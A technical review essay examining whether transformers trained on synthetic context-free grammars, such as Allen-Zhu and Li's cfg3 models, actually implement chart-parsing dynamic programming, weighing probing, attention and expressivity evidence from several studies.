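In words, if a c has just ended at j, and a b with a rule that begins with c could have started where that c started, then the next symbol in that rule can follow. Whenever a symbol can follow, so can the first symbol of any of its rules. This second step needs no attention because all the information it uses is already at position j.

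On the prefix ab, the two recurrences need these reads:

| Position | Already there | Reads | Finds there | Concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over (0,1] | position 0 | X and S can start here | B and Y can follow |
| 2 | B over (1,2] | position 1 | A ended here | X over (0,2] |
| 2 | B over (1,2] | position 1 | Y can start here | D can follow |
| 2 | X over (0,2] | position 0 | S can start here | C can follow |

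Position 0 is the start marker in the trained networks. After ab, either C or D can follow, so the next symbol can be c or d, which is correct.

Position 2 attends to position 1 for two unrelated reasons. It needs to build an X, which belongs to the tree of abc but not that of abd, and to continue a Y, which belongs to the tree of abd. The attention weight from 2 to 1 would be large in either case, so an observer can't tell from the weight alone whether the head copied one fact, the other, or both.

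In the second recurrence, position i usually ends a constituent of a different level from the one that ends at j, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that attention also favours the nearest ends at different levels. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the two recurrences together call for reads of the nearest earlier end at the same level and at other levels, so nearly any preference for nearby constituent ends would fit. The probes at constituent ends also looked only for constituents that had ended there. Nobody tested whether position 1 stores the fact that a Y can start next, although half of the proposed program depends on facts of that kind.

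The yes-or-no version also lacks the weights that exact prediction needs, such as 0.6 for the C and 0.4 for the D after ab. Allen-Zhu and Li correctly note that the version with probabilities uses similar reads, but they don't discuss it further. Training rewards accurate probabilities, so a well-trained network would have to match the version with probabilities.

### The rule has to apply somewhere

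A read delivers b to position j, but it doesn't check whether the grammar has a rule a → b c, which depends on both b and c. In a made-up grammar with the rules P → L L, P → R R, Q → L R and Q → R L, neither the left part nor the right part alone helps decide between P and Q. Adding a score for the left part to a score for the right part can't separate them either. The network needs a nonlinear step, and the feed-forward layer is the natural place for it.

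Theorists who build parsing transformers by hand usually put the rule-matching step in the feed-forward layers. In the construction in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, attention gathers the parts of a constituent, and a feed-forward layer acts as a look-up table, matching them against the memorised rules. Jerad and colleagues also use feed-forward layers to go through the rules.

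Zhao and colleagues give a different construction, in which the vector at each position holds the inside probabilities of the spans that start there and of the spans that end there. A head at the first position of a new span attends to the last position and multiplies the two positions' vectors, with a matrix of the grammar's rule probabilities between them. The first position's vector lists the possible left parts and the last position's vector lists the possible right parts, so a single attention score applies all the rules for one nonterminal and sums over every split point. The construction replaces softmax with a function that passes the raw score through, so GPT-2 couldn't copy it directly. But the computation is exactly the inside recurrence, and its heads connect the two edges of a constituent without attending to the split point. The need to read i from j therefore comes from where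 a network stores its intermediate results, not from dynamic programming itself.

Causal masking prevents GPT-2 from seeing later tokens, so it has fewer places to store a finished constituent than Zhao and colleagues' network, which can see the whole string. Any left-to-right network that represents finished constituents has to do so at their ends or later, whatever method it uses to find them. Representations right at the ends therefore show where the network stores constituents, but they don't favour a chart parser over other methods.

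Even with that layout, attention doesn't have to be selective. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's models with attention that can't depend on the string, each layer has eight heads, which average over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols with equal weight, so no head can pick out a constituent end. Yet on cfg3f the full probe reads nonterminals from this model as accurately as from the relative-attention model, at 95.8% against 94.8% on level 4 and 93.2% against 92.9% on level 3. The uniform model also generates valid strings better than the original GPT-2 design, though not as well as relative attention does. Information from i still has to reach j, but it can arrive mixed with everything else in a window, and later layers can separate it. The claim that position j must read position i is therefore too strong, because no head has to single out i.

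### Carrying the left edge

To combine b and c, a parser has to know that b ends exactly where c begins. Suppose the example grammar also had the rule Z → A C. In abc, an A covers (0, 1] and a C covers (2, 3], but CKY never combines them because the b lies between them. A network that stored only "an A ends here" at position 1 and "a C ends here" at position 3 might well combine them and wrongly conclude that a Z ends at 3, so it also has to keep track of where the C starts. When it combines two neighbours, the new constituent inherits its left edge from its left part, so k has to be copied from i to j together with b.

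The probe labels don't include left edges, but in cfg3 trees the right edges determine them. Every level of a cfg3 tree covers the whole string without gaps, so each level-4 constituent begins right after the previous one ends. If the network has marked all the level-4 ends correctly, a head can find a constituent's left edge by attending to the nearest earlier level-4 end, without a stored pointer. In this sense, Allen-Zhu and Li are right that the hidden states together contain enough information to determine every item on the true tree.

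The shortcut works only while there is one tree to follow. If two analyses of the same prefix put level-4 ends in different places, the nearest earlier end also differs between them, so a parser that pursues both has to record a left edge for each candidate.

### A parse tree is much smaller than a chart

Allen-Zhu and Li call the on-tree items the "backbone" of the program, and the probes test only for these.

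This leaves most of a full chart untested. In cfg3f, a level-6 nonterminal covers 2 or 3 symbols, a level-5 nonterminal covers 4 to 9, and so on up to level 2, where a nonterminal covers 32 to 243. That makes 306 combinations of level and length. With three nonterminals per level, 918 possible chart items end at any position far enough into the string, leaving aside the start symbol. At most five of them are on the true tree. Most of the others will be false for any given string, but some will be true, and a chart parser has to determine which. The network has only 768 numbers per position in which to record the answers. That doesn't rule out a full chart, because networks can store more features than they have numbers by letting the features overlap, but evidence about five items can't establish one.

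The true tree also lacks reuse, the feature that makes dynamic programming worthwhile. In the chart of abc, the parser finds the A over (0, 1] once and uses it twice, in the X over (0, 2] and in the S that it builds with the Y. In a single parse tree, every constituent below the root has exactly one parent, so nothing is used twice. A network could build the true tree from the bottom up, with correct nonterminals at every end and reads between all the right neighbours, and never share a result between competing analyses. Many procedures that aren't dynamic programs have storage and a recurrence, such as keeping a running total of a column of numbers.

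Jerad and colleagues point out that a true item guarantees that some rule and split produced it, but the split isn't known in advance, so a recognizer has to consider all the candidates. For the S over abc, position 3 has to pair the A from position 1 with the Y, and the X from position 2 with the C. A head that attends to both positions returns a weighted average of the A and the X, which doesn't preserve where each came from unless the values carry positions. The network could use different heads or layers for different splits, or let the values carry more information. The attention averages can't show whether a network does either of these or simply reads the one correct split.

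Jerad and colleagues' construction for unambiguous grammars shows what a full chart in a transformer can look like. It adds a blank symbol to the input for every possible item, and the vector at that symbol records whether the item is true, false or not yet known. The network updates all the items in parallel, including those that don't belong to a parse of the whole string, even though every string in the language has only one parse. The important attention is between blank symbols, so a researcher who looked for attention between constituent ends would miss the algorithm.

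A different kind of probe could detect more of the chart's items, depending on what it is trained to predict. Zhao and colleagues probed masked models for the product of inside and outside probabilities. This product is 0 for the X in abd, just as it is for a span that no nonterminal can produce. So for strings with a single parse, their probe can't find off-tree items, but a probe for the inside probability alone could.

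### Exponentially many programs and one backbone

Allen-Zhu and Li answer the complaint that they never identify a specific program by arguing that looking for one inside a network would be hopeless, because the same recurrence has exponentially many implementations. A program can try split points in any order, stop as soon as one succeeds, and break rules with three symbols into pairs in different ways. They argue that it is more sensible to look for what all the programs share, namely the backbone and the reads that connect it.

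The number of programs is enormous. For a string of only ten symbols, CKY could try the split points in its 45 cells for spans longer than one symbol in more than 10⁶³ orders. But nearly all of this variety disappears in a transformer, because an attention head weighs all earlier positions at once instead of looping over split points. Two programs that differ only in loop order also fill in the same chart, so a probe for the chart's contents would give the same result for both. Far fewer variations would show up inside a network, and researchers could test them one at a time. They include which off-tree items the program keeps and how it splits longer rules.

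The order in which a parser combines the parts of a longer rule changes which positions attention should read. Suppose a → b c d, with the three parts ending at i₁, i₂ and j. If the parser combines b and c at i₂ and then adds d at j, every read goes to the nearest earlier end of the same level. If it combines c and d first, position j also has to read i₁, which is two ends back. Corrected attention is highest at the nearest end and falls off with each further one, which fits combining b and c first somewhat better.

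The claim that only the backbone is necessary also needs qualifying. Verifying the items in the right tree is enough to prove that the string belongs to the language, but a parser can't limit itself to the backbone before it has found that tree. A left-to-right predictor also can't always determine the backbone from the prefix, because the backbone depends on symbols that haven't arrived, as with the X over ab. Correct next-symbol predictors must therefore keep track of everything the prefix leaves open, which is more than the tree contains. A network doesn't have to store this information as separate chart items, though, because it could merge analyses that lead to the same predictions.

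In cfg3f, the prefix may be less ambiguous than the grammar's design suggests. One symbol after a constituent ends, the network's hidden states nearly always identify it correctly, so competing analyses can usually be ruled out quickly. It may still take a lot of searching to discover that only one analysis is left, but a network could often be right by waiting one symbol and then committing to its best guess.

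The claim can still be refuted when it is limited to the backbone. The masked model DeBERTa failed the probing tests near the root, and GPT could have failed in the same way. But passing the tests is much weaker evidence for dynamic programming than failing them is against it. If an oracle gave a parser the correct tree as it read the string, the parser would only have to join neighbouring constituents as instructed. It would store the right nonterminals at constituent ends and read from one end to the nearest earlier one. It would pass every test of the backbone without searching, keeping a chart or comparing alternatives.

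### Five claims of increasing strength

"The network does dynamic programming" bundles together several claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence from the cfg3 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The hidden states contain the nonterminals of the true tree | Strong, from probes with an untrained control |
| Routing | Heads carry these nonterminals from one constituent end to the next | Partial: the attention weights fit, but there was no test of what the heads copy |
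| Combination | The network applies the grammar's rules to what arrives | Indirect: larger constituents become readable in later layers |
| Full chart | The network keeps items that may turn out to be off-tree, and sums over alternatives | No direct evidence from inside the network |
| Causal use | Changing a stored item changes the predictions as the algorithm would | None |

The untrained control establishes that the trained network encodes the nonterminals. Attention plausibly moves information between positions as dynamic programming would require, but the evidence for this is averages of attention weights, and the uniform model shows that a network can encode the same nonterminals without such routing.

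The order in which nonterminals become detectable across the layers is some evidence that the model combines children into parents, but methods that never do this could produce the same order. Ruling them out would require showing that the later layers use the child nonterminals.

The evidence on whether the models sum over alternative analyses is behavioural and mixed. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the average gap between the models' next-symbol probabilities and the grammar's own, which sum over every analysis of the prefix. On the easy grammar from the Penn Treebank, a network with 1.3 million weights reduced the gap to about 0.001. But competing analyses matter little in that grammar, and on harder ones a small average could hide errors at the few positions where several analyses remain possible. Their models also learned grammars whose complete strings have several parses, which a method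 that follows one tree might have struggled with.

Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman reached a more negative conclusion in *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers to output parses for strings from three random grammars with different amounts of ambiguity. The transformers did worse as ambiguity increased, which they took as a sign that the networks weren't doing CKY-like processing. The inference is reasonable, since CKY is exact however ambiguous the grammar is. It isn't conclusive, because a network could run an imperfect version of CKY whose errors grow with the number of live items. These networks were also trained on a different task from GPT's, so the result doesn't establish how GPT processes cfg3f.

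Causal use is partly independent of the other claims. A network could rely on its stored nonterminals for every prediction but have computed them without a chart. It could also contain a complete chart that doesn't affect its predictions. A network implements dynamic programming, in the sense that its states play the roles of the algorithm's variables, only if it contains the full chart and uses it to make predictions. Testing this requires intervening on the network's internals.

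### How the wording gets stronger

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly choose words that match the evidence for presence and routing. In the preprint's abstract, the attention patterns "resemble" the information passing in a dynamic program, and in the published abstract they "align closely with" its information flow. In the body of the paper, they say the models "largely mimic" dynamic programming. They go further in an appendix remark, where they call the nearest-end pattern strong evidence of "implementing some variant of dynamic programming". The abstract also says that the strings require dynamic programming to parse, which describes the task, but a reader can easily take it as a description of the network.

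Later papers tend to drop the hedges. Jerad and colleagues write that the probing shows that transformers "simulate a dynamic program" over items with a start, a nonterminal and an end, and implement memory reads to combine the solutions. But Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test whether transformers combine solutions, and their labels left out the start positions. "Simulate" is also a technical term. When Zhao and colleagues prove that a transformer simulates the inside-outside algorithm, they mean that its layers compute every inside and outside probability, and readers might expect something similar when the word is used of a trained network. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Jerad and colleagues write more carefully that transformers "seem to implement" some form of parallel parsing and that interpretability results "hint" at the syntactic information they use.

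*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* similarly goes beyond the evidence in summarising Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. It says that specialised heads "execute a bottom-up parsing strategy" and gather information from child nodes to form the parent. The averages show heads favouring constituent ends, but the claim that they form parents is an interpretation. The paper also says that linear probes recover the DP(k, j, a) values themselves, although the probes predicted nonterminals and end positions. Its discussion of limitations, however, says that the findings suggest such structures may emerge in training "but without a detailed analysis".

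Zhao and colleagues describe their own trained models as doing "a form of approximate parsing" related to the inside-outside algorithm. They had probed for the probabilities that the algorithm computes, which gives more direct evidence about alternative parses than probing for a single tree. Even so, their claim is weaker than those in later summaries of Allen-Zhu and Li.

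## Can a transformer of fixed depth run a chart parser at all?

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 768 numbers per position. If a network that size could not fill a chart for a 300-symbol string, the claim that it keeps a full chart would be false regardless of the probe results. Theorists have constructed transformers that provably parse, and comparing their sizes with GPT-2 small's shows which versions of the claim are possible. None of these transformers would fit inside GPT-2 small, but some of the obstacles disappear for cfg3 strings.

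### One layer for each span length

Zhao and colleagues fill the chart in the textbook order, from short spans to long ones, using one layer per length. A second pass then computes the outside probabilities from long spans to short ones. Together the two passes take 2L − 1 layers for strings of up to L symbols, which is 599 layers for 300 symbols and 1,457 for the longest cfg3 strings. A next-symbol predictor can skip the outside pass, but the inside pass alone takes about 300 layers for 300 symbols.

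The network also needs one head per nonterminal in each layer and 2NL + 1 numbers per position, where N is the number of nonterminals and L is the string length. For cfg3f, which has 16 nonterminals, a 300-symbol string requires 16 heads per layer and 9,601 numbers per position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which is close to enough, but only 768 numbers per position, which is 12.5 times too few. Splitting the three-symbol rules in two would add nonterminals and raise both requirements.

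Zhao and colleagues ran into the same problem with English. A grammar from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 nonterminals, so for a 25-word sentence the construction needs 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per position. They made it smaller by keeping only the most frequent nonterminals and compressing their probabilities. For a sentence of length L, the reduced version has 15 heads per layer and 40L numbers per position, and its score for recovering the brackets of a sentence falls from 78.8 to 71.3 out of 100. But it still has about 2L layers, and depth is where GPT-2 small is furthest from the construction.

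### One round for each level of the grammar

The short-to-long order works for every grammar, but some grammars need far fewer sequential steps. In a grammar whose trees branch only to the left, a constituent of 300 symbols may contain one of 299, which contains one of 298, and so on, and CKY has to build each one before the constituent that contains it. In cfg3 trees, a constituent depends only on constituents one level closer to the terminals, so the longest chain has six links.

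Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, define a chart parser that takes advantage of this. Their grammars have random rules but otherwise closely resemble cfg3, with a fixed number of levels and rules of two or three symbols. The parser computes all the cells of one level from the cells of the level below. It uses the inside recurrence, with an extra term for the three-symbol rules:

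Σ over rules N → A B C, Σ over j < m of p(N → A B C) × inside(A, i, j) × inside(B, j, m) × inside(C, m, k)

The parser handles all the lengths at a level together, so it needs six rounds for any cfg3 string, whether the string has 64 symbols or 729.

GPT-2 small's 12 layers would allow two for each of six rounds, but predicting the next symbol takes more rounds. Allen-Zhu and Li's second recurrence, which determines what can follow a prefix, works from the top down. Which level-3 symbols can come next depends on which level-2 symbols could have started earlier, and so on down to the terminals. Five rounds up to level 2 and six rounds down make 11, which just fits within 12 layers if one layer can combine three parts at once. If each three-symbol rule takes two layers, the upward pass alone takes ten. A trained network could save some layers by recognising short constituents whole, since a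 level-5 constituent has at most nine symbols.

Saving depth in this way requires more heads per layer. In Zhao and colleagues' network, one head computes the probabilities of one nonterminal at one span length. Rearranged by level, the network would need 918 heads, one for each combination of nonterminal and possible length. Level 2 alone would need 636, while GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. The design also wouldn't work with causal masking, because the first position of a span would have to store information about later symbols.

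GPT-2 small does more than enough arithmetic to run CKY on a string of 300 symbols. CKY tries about 4.5 million combinations of span and split point for each two-part rule. cfg3f has at most 64 rules, or 128 after they are split into two-part rules, so the total stays below 600 million. GPT-2 small uses nearly all of its 86 million weights at every position, or roughly 26 billion multiplications for the same string. But nobody has shown how to arrange CKY's steps in 12 layers of 12 heads.

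### Does the chart fit in the hidden states?

A string of 300 symbols has 45,150 spans. With 15 nonterminals below the start symbol, that makes 677,250 cells, but most of them could never be true, because each level allows only certain lengths. Imposing those limits leaves about a quarter of the cells:

| Level | Possible lengths | Spans of those lengths | Cells, with three nonterminals |
|---|---|---|---|
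| 6 | 2 to 3 | 597 | 1,791 |
| 5 | 4 to 9 | 1,767 | 5,301 |
| 4 | 8 to 27 | 5,670 | 17,010 |
| 3 | 16 to 81 | 16,665 | 49,995 |
| 2 | 32 to 243 | 34,662 | 103,986 |
| Total | | 59,361 | 178,083 |

The start symbol adds one more cell, for the whole string. The hidden states after any one layer contain 300 × 768 = 230,400 numbers. A chart with one number per cell would therefore fit, taking up 77% of the space.

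If the network stores each chart cell at the position where its span ends, early positions hold few cells and late positions hold many. More than 768 cells end at each position from 194 onward, and 918 end at each position from 243 onward. The network has only 768 numbers at each position, and these also have to encode the symbol, its position and the evidence for the next prediction.

The true tree is much smaller than the chart. Every constituent in a cfg3 tree has at least two parts, so a tree with 300 leaves has at most 299 constituents, or about one for every 600 chart cells. A network that tracked only the true tree would have plenty of room to store it.

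These counts make it unlikely that a researcher would find one dedicated number per cell at the cell's right edge, but they rule out little else. Features can overlap with little interference when most of them are absent, as most cells are in any given string. A parser can also leave out many cells. Earley's, for example, only looks for constituents that could start at a given position in view of what came before. The chart also contains no information beyond the string itself, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate the entropy of cfg3f, the average information in one string, at only about 268 bits. Once the network has stored the string, it has stored everything that determines the chart. Counting numbers can't show whether the network works out the entries, or whether it does so in a form that later layers can use, so the fact that 178,000 is less than 230,400 is no evidence that GPT-2 small keeps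 a chart.

### Strings of unlimited length

Most theoretical work addresses the harder question of whether one network could parse strings of any length. Jerad and colleagues prove that transformers can recognise every context-free language if they can use looping and padding. Looping means running the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, and padding means adding blank symbols to give the network more vectors to work with. In their general construction, the number of loops is proportional to log N for a string of N symbols, and the number of blanks is proportional to N⁶.

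The logarithm comes from cutting the parse tree in the middle instead of building it from the bottom. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size, as Camille Jordan proved in 1869. The algorithm cuts there, then cuts the pieces the same way, finishing in at most about 2 log₂(2N) steps, or 20 for 300 symbols. Cutting out the middle of a tree leaves a constituent with a hole in it, so the algorithm needs a new kind of chart item. In the example grammar, "an S over (0, 3] with a Y missing from (1, 3]" is true of both abc and abd, because an A followed by any Y makes an S. Such an item has four positions, two for the outer span and two for the hole, so there are on the order of N⁴ of them. Each can break up at any of about N² inner spans, so the algorithm has to consider on the order of N⁶ combinations. For 300 symbols, N⁶ is about 7 × 10¹⁴.

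Unambiguous grammars need less padding but more loops. The padding is proportional to N³, which is 27 million for 300 symbols, and the number of loops is proportional to (log N)². If the grammar is also linear, meaning that each rule has at most one nonterminal on its right-hand side, padding proportional to N² and loops proportional to log N are enough.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no looping can't run a chart parser for every context-free language unless a widely held conjecture is false. Such a transformer can compute only what a certain type of fixed-depth circuit can, a class of problems called TC⁰. The class NC¹ contains TC⁰ and allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is evaluating a formula such as "(true or false) and true". The formulas that come out true form a context-free language, so a fixed-depth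 transformer that could recognise every context-free language would disprove the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

None of this limits a network trained on cfg3, because the argument concerns a single network given ever longer strings, and cfg3 strings have at most 729 symbols. A large enough circuit of small fixed depth can recognise any finite language, for example by listing its strings, so for cfg3 the only issue is size. The grammar also always uses six rounds of rewriting, and parsing level by level takes fewer rounds than the general algorithm's 20. The limit would matter if the grammar kept gaining levels. Each level at least doubles the length of a string, so the number of levels would grow with the logarithm of the length, and a level-by-level parser would need more layers. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that deeper and more complex grammars would need larger networks and longer training.

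Jerad and colleagues also trained small networks to test whether looping helps in practice. The largest gain was on true-or-false formulas with each operator written after its operands, where the best of five runs improved from 67% to 75% accuracy. When the operators stood between the operands, looping alone lowered accuracy from 80% to 78%, and looping with padding raised it to 81%. The experiments used padding proportional to N, far less than the theorems require for most context-free languages. No version exceeded 94% even on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, which fixed-depth transformers can recognise in theory, so training probably limited these networks more than depth did.

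### A separate parser for each tree shape

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* comes closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's setting. It constructs a left-to-right transformer that predicts the next symbol for grammars whose trees all have the same depth d. Its attention weights depend only on the positions of the symbols, not on what the symbols are. Such attention would seem unable to find the ends of constituents, which fall in different places in different strings.

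The construction gets around this by listing tree shapes, where a shape is a parse tree without its labels. Each possible shape has its own head in every layer and its own part of the residual stream. The head works as if the string had that shape, so the positions alone determine which earlier symbols it groups together. If the feed-forward layer then finds no rule that matches those symbols, the network records a blank for that constituent. After d layers, 5d + 7 extra feed-forward layers work from the top level down to find which terminals each shape allows next, and the output layer adds up the results. For a tree as deep as cfg3's, that means six ordinary layers and 37 feed-forward ones.

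Within one shape, this is bottom-up parsing with stored intermediate results, but different shapes share no results. The string abc has two trees with different shapes, and a network built this way (after lengthening the shorter branches so that all have the same depth) would find the A over (0, 1] once for each. For two shapes that differ only in the last ten symbols of a 300-symbol string, it would repeat the work on the first 290. The paper calls its construction dynamic programming, but that term fits only the work within a single shape. The construction still saves a lot compared with memorising strings, since a single shape can cover exponentially many of them.

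The effect of the missing reuse depends on the number of shapes. Parley and colleagues show that, near the typical string length, this number grows as 2 to the power of the number of branching nodes, because each node can split in two or in three. With six rounds of branching and an average of 2.5 parts per split, a typical cfg3 tree has about 162 such nodes, which gives roughly 6 × 10⁴⁸ shapes. Some cfg3f nonterminals may have rules of only one length, which would lower the figure, but it would still be far above the 12 heads in each layer.

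The theorem doesn't strictly cover cfg3f. It requires all the rules for a nonterminal to have the same length, but in the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, the nonterminal 8 can become either 1 2 or 3 1 1. It also assumes that the string starts at the first position, whereas their training windows usually begin partway through one. The theorem's bounds grow in proportion to the number of shapes, which grows exponentially with string length, so they don't support its paper's claim that they predict GPT-2 small could learn these grammars without exponential growth in size. The same paper says that, for the Penn Treebank, this dependence on shapes keeps the result from giving tight bounds.

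The constructed network also has to meet a lower standard than GPT-2 small. It only has to give almost no probability to symbols that can't come next. If c should follow the prefix ab with probability 0.7 and d with probability 0.3, a network that gave c all the probability would pass.

Trained networks evidently use a method that takes fewer resources. Allen-Zhu and Li's position-only version of the relative-attention model has 12 heads per layer, and its attention weights are the same for every string. On cfg3f, the average gap between its next-symbol probabilities and the true ones was 0.00093, compared with 0.00043 for full relative attention and 0.00455 for the original GPT-2 design. Twelve heads per layer are far too few to give each of 10⁴⁸ shapes its own head. To predict this well, the network has to reuse work across shapes, as a chart parser does, or discard most of them early,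 or do both.

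## Do other grammar-trained models show the same computation?

Other researchers besides Allen-Zhu and Li have trained transformers on strings from a formal grammar and then looked inside them. If networks with other grammars and training tasks also build large constituents out of small ones, the cfg3 results are less likely to depend on the details of one family of grammars. Zhao and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words in sentences from a grammar of English. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues used strings whose parse trees all have the same shape. In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026), Zhou, Wang and Yang trained next-symbol predictors. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (2026), Parley trained networks to predict only the last symbol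 of a string, and notes that Zhou and colleagues had also used a single tree shape.

| Study | Training task | Tree shapes | Analysis of attention | Changes made inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Fill in masked words | Many, which the network has to infer | Average distance only | None |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | Name the root, or fill in one masked symbol | One | Average maps for each layer | None |
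| Zhou and colleagues | Predict every next symbol | One | None mentioned in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Parley | Predict the last symbol | One, or 1,872 | None | None |

The tree shapes matter most for the claim about chart parsing. If every string has the same tree shape, a network can learn once which positions belong together. It never has to choose between different ways to split the string, which is the choice a chart is designed to handle.

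### Masked words from a grammar of English

Zhao and colleagues generated ten million sentences, averaging 25 words, from a grammar estimated from the Penn Treebank. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 1 to 12 layers on these sentences. They also proved that the inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions of masked words on this kind of data. The algorithm calculates each candidate word's exact probability of filling the gap by adding up all the parses of the surrounding words, weighted by probability. A network that approaches the best possible score must therefore make nearly the same predictions as the algorithm, though it could compute them differently.

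With their first probes, the researchers tried to rebuild the parse tree. Any two neighbouring words have a smallest constituent that contains both. The probe predicts how much higher or lower in the tree this constituent is than the one for the previous pair, and these predictions are enough to place the brackets. They scored the brackets with F1, which is 100 only if the probe finds every constituent and adds no false ones. Inside-outside with the true grammar scores only 81.6 on these sentences, because an ambiguous sentence could have come from more than one tree.

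| What the probe reads | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before the first layer | below 41 | below 41 |
| Best layer of a 1-layer model | 63.2 | 64.8 |
| Best layer of a 3-layer model | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Best layer of a 12-layer model | 71.3 | 73.7 |

Probes score much higher on the trained layers than on the unprocessed word vectors, so the networks do add syntactic information. But a single layer supplies most of it, and a one-layer network can't combine constituents into larger ones over many steps. Zhao and colleagues also gave a probe only the unprocessed vectors of three neighbouring words, and it scored 62.7 F1. F1 counts every constituent equally, and in a balanced binary tree half of the constituents cover only two words, so a probe can score well by getting the short ones right.

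The second set of probes comes closer to the algorithm. It targets the product of inside and outside probability for a span, using the vectors at the span's first and last words. Since English sentences have many parses, this target gives partial credit to competing analyses, which the cfg3 probes could not do. It leaves out the type of phrase, however, because the researchers kept only the largest value over all nonterminals. As a control, they assigned a random number to every pair of words and trained the same probes to predict that instead. The table gives the correlation between prediction and target for the 12-layer model on sentences from the Penn Treebank:

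| Span length in words | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe, random targets | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Neural-network probe, random targets | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The evidence is good for short spans. But at ten words, the linear probe does worse on the real probabilities than on random numbers, and the neural-network probe's lead over its control shrinks from 0.27 to 0.09. With the neural-network probe, the 1-layer model scores 0.68 at this length, the same as the 12-layer model's control. These results support the view that masked models encode how plausible short phrases are, but they are much weaker evidence about the long spans for which a parser needs its stored results.

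When Zhao and colleagues compared the order of the probe's predictions with the true order, the correlation at ten words fell from 0.78 to 0.43. Most spans have a probability close to zero, and the probe couldn't rank them. It mainly picks out the few spans that are likely constituents.

Zhao and colleagues examined attention only by computing, for each head, the average distance between a word and the words it attends to. In sentences of about 24 words, some heads in the first layer average no more than three words, and some in later layers average more than twelve. This resembles their hand-built network, which handles one span length per layer, except that the trained heads in a single layer cover several lengths. Nearly any network that processes text would also be expected to read nearby words first. They acknowledge that the model may use "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside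 algorithm" that happens to contain the same probabilities.

### Belief propagation when the tree is known

Garnier-Brun and colleagues deliberately removed most of the difficulty of parsing. Each string is 16 symbols long, and its parse tree always has the same shape, a balanced binary tree with four levels of branching. Every level uses the same four symbols. Each of the 16 possible pairs of symbols has exactly one possible parent, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole tree from the bottom up without choosing between alternatives.

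For such data the optimal method is belief propagation, a general way of working out the probabilities of unknown quantities that depend on one another. It passes summaries of the evidence, called messages, along the links between them. On a binary tree, one message goes up from each node and one comes down to it:

up(a) = Σ over b, c of p(a → b c) × up(b) × up(c)

down(b) = Σ over a, c of p(a → b c) × down(a) × up(c)

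Here b and c are the left and right parts of a, and a similar formula gives the message down to c. Multiplying a node's two messages gives the probability of each candidate symbol, up to a constant.

These are the inside and outside recurrences without the sums over split points. Those sums are unnecessary when the tree is known, because each constituent has one span and one split. For 16 symbols, belief propagation combines two parts 15 times per pass, while CKY tries 680 combinations of span and split point for every rule.

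The small grammar from earlier illustrates the effect of the missing sum. Suppose the string is ab followed by a masked symbol. If the first two symbols form a constituent, the tree uses S → X C and the masked symbol must be c. If the last two form a constituent, the tree uses S → A Y, and the masked symbol is c with probability 0.25 and d with probability 0.75. Belief propagation gives one of these two answers, depending on which tree shape it receives. When the shape is unknown, the correct probability of c is 0.7, the mixture worked out earlier. Inside-outside computes this without running belief propagation separately on every shape.

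### Networks that match belief propagation

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers with four layers, one head per layer and no causal mask. One version learned to name the root symbol and another to fill in a single masked symbol. Both were nearly as accurate as belief propagation, and their probabilities were close to the exact ones. The masked version's probabilities also stayed close, with more scatter, on strings drawn uniformly at random, which are quite unlike the training data.

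Another test used truncated data. In the full data, shared ancestors link all 16 symbols. The truncated versions keep these links only within blocks of 8, 4 or 2 symbols, or treat each symbol as its own block, and draw the blocks independently given the root. Each version has its own form of belief propagation, which is exact for that version but not for the others. The researchers trained networks to predict the root on truncated data, then tested them on full data. The networks matched the accuracy of the algorithm for their training data, although better predictions were possible. Networks trained on full data and tested on truncated data also matched the algorithm for their training data.

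The networks therefore make roughly the same errors as belief propagation does when it starts from the wrong assumptions. This is good evidence that the networks and belief propagation compute the same function, but it doesn't show how the networks compute it, because any exact inference method would give the same probabilities.

The evidence about method comes from attention maps, which Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged over 10,000 strings. When the symbols in the training data are independent, attention is nearly uniform. When symbols are linked only within pairs, attention concentrates on neighbours. With the full hierarchy, the four layers join neighbours first and larger blocks later, as the upward pass of belief propagation does. Probe results are consistent with this. From the vector at a single position, probes recover that symbol's ancestors up to about as many levels as the network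 has run layers. On networks trained with truncated data, they find ancestors only up to the level where the truncation begins, so the probes aren't computing the ancestors themselves.

Changing the structure of the data and observing how attention changes is a stronger design than inspecting one trained network. But when every tree has the same shape, a head can learn a fixed table of positions, in which position 1 reads position 2, then positions 3 and 4, and so on. The head then never has to locate the end of a constituent. Allen-Zhu and Li's corrected attention weights measure that ability.

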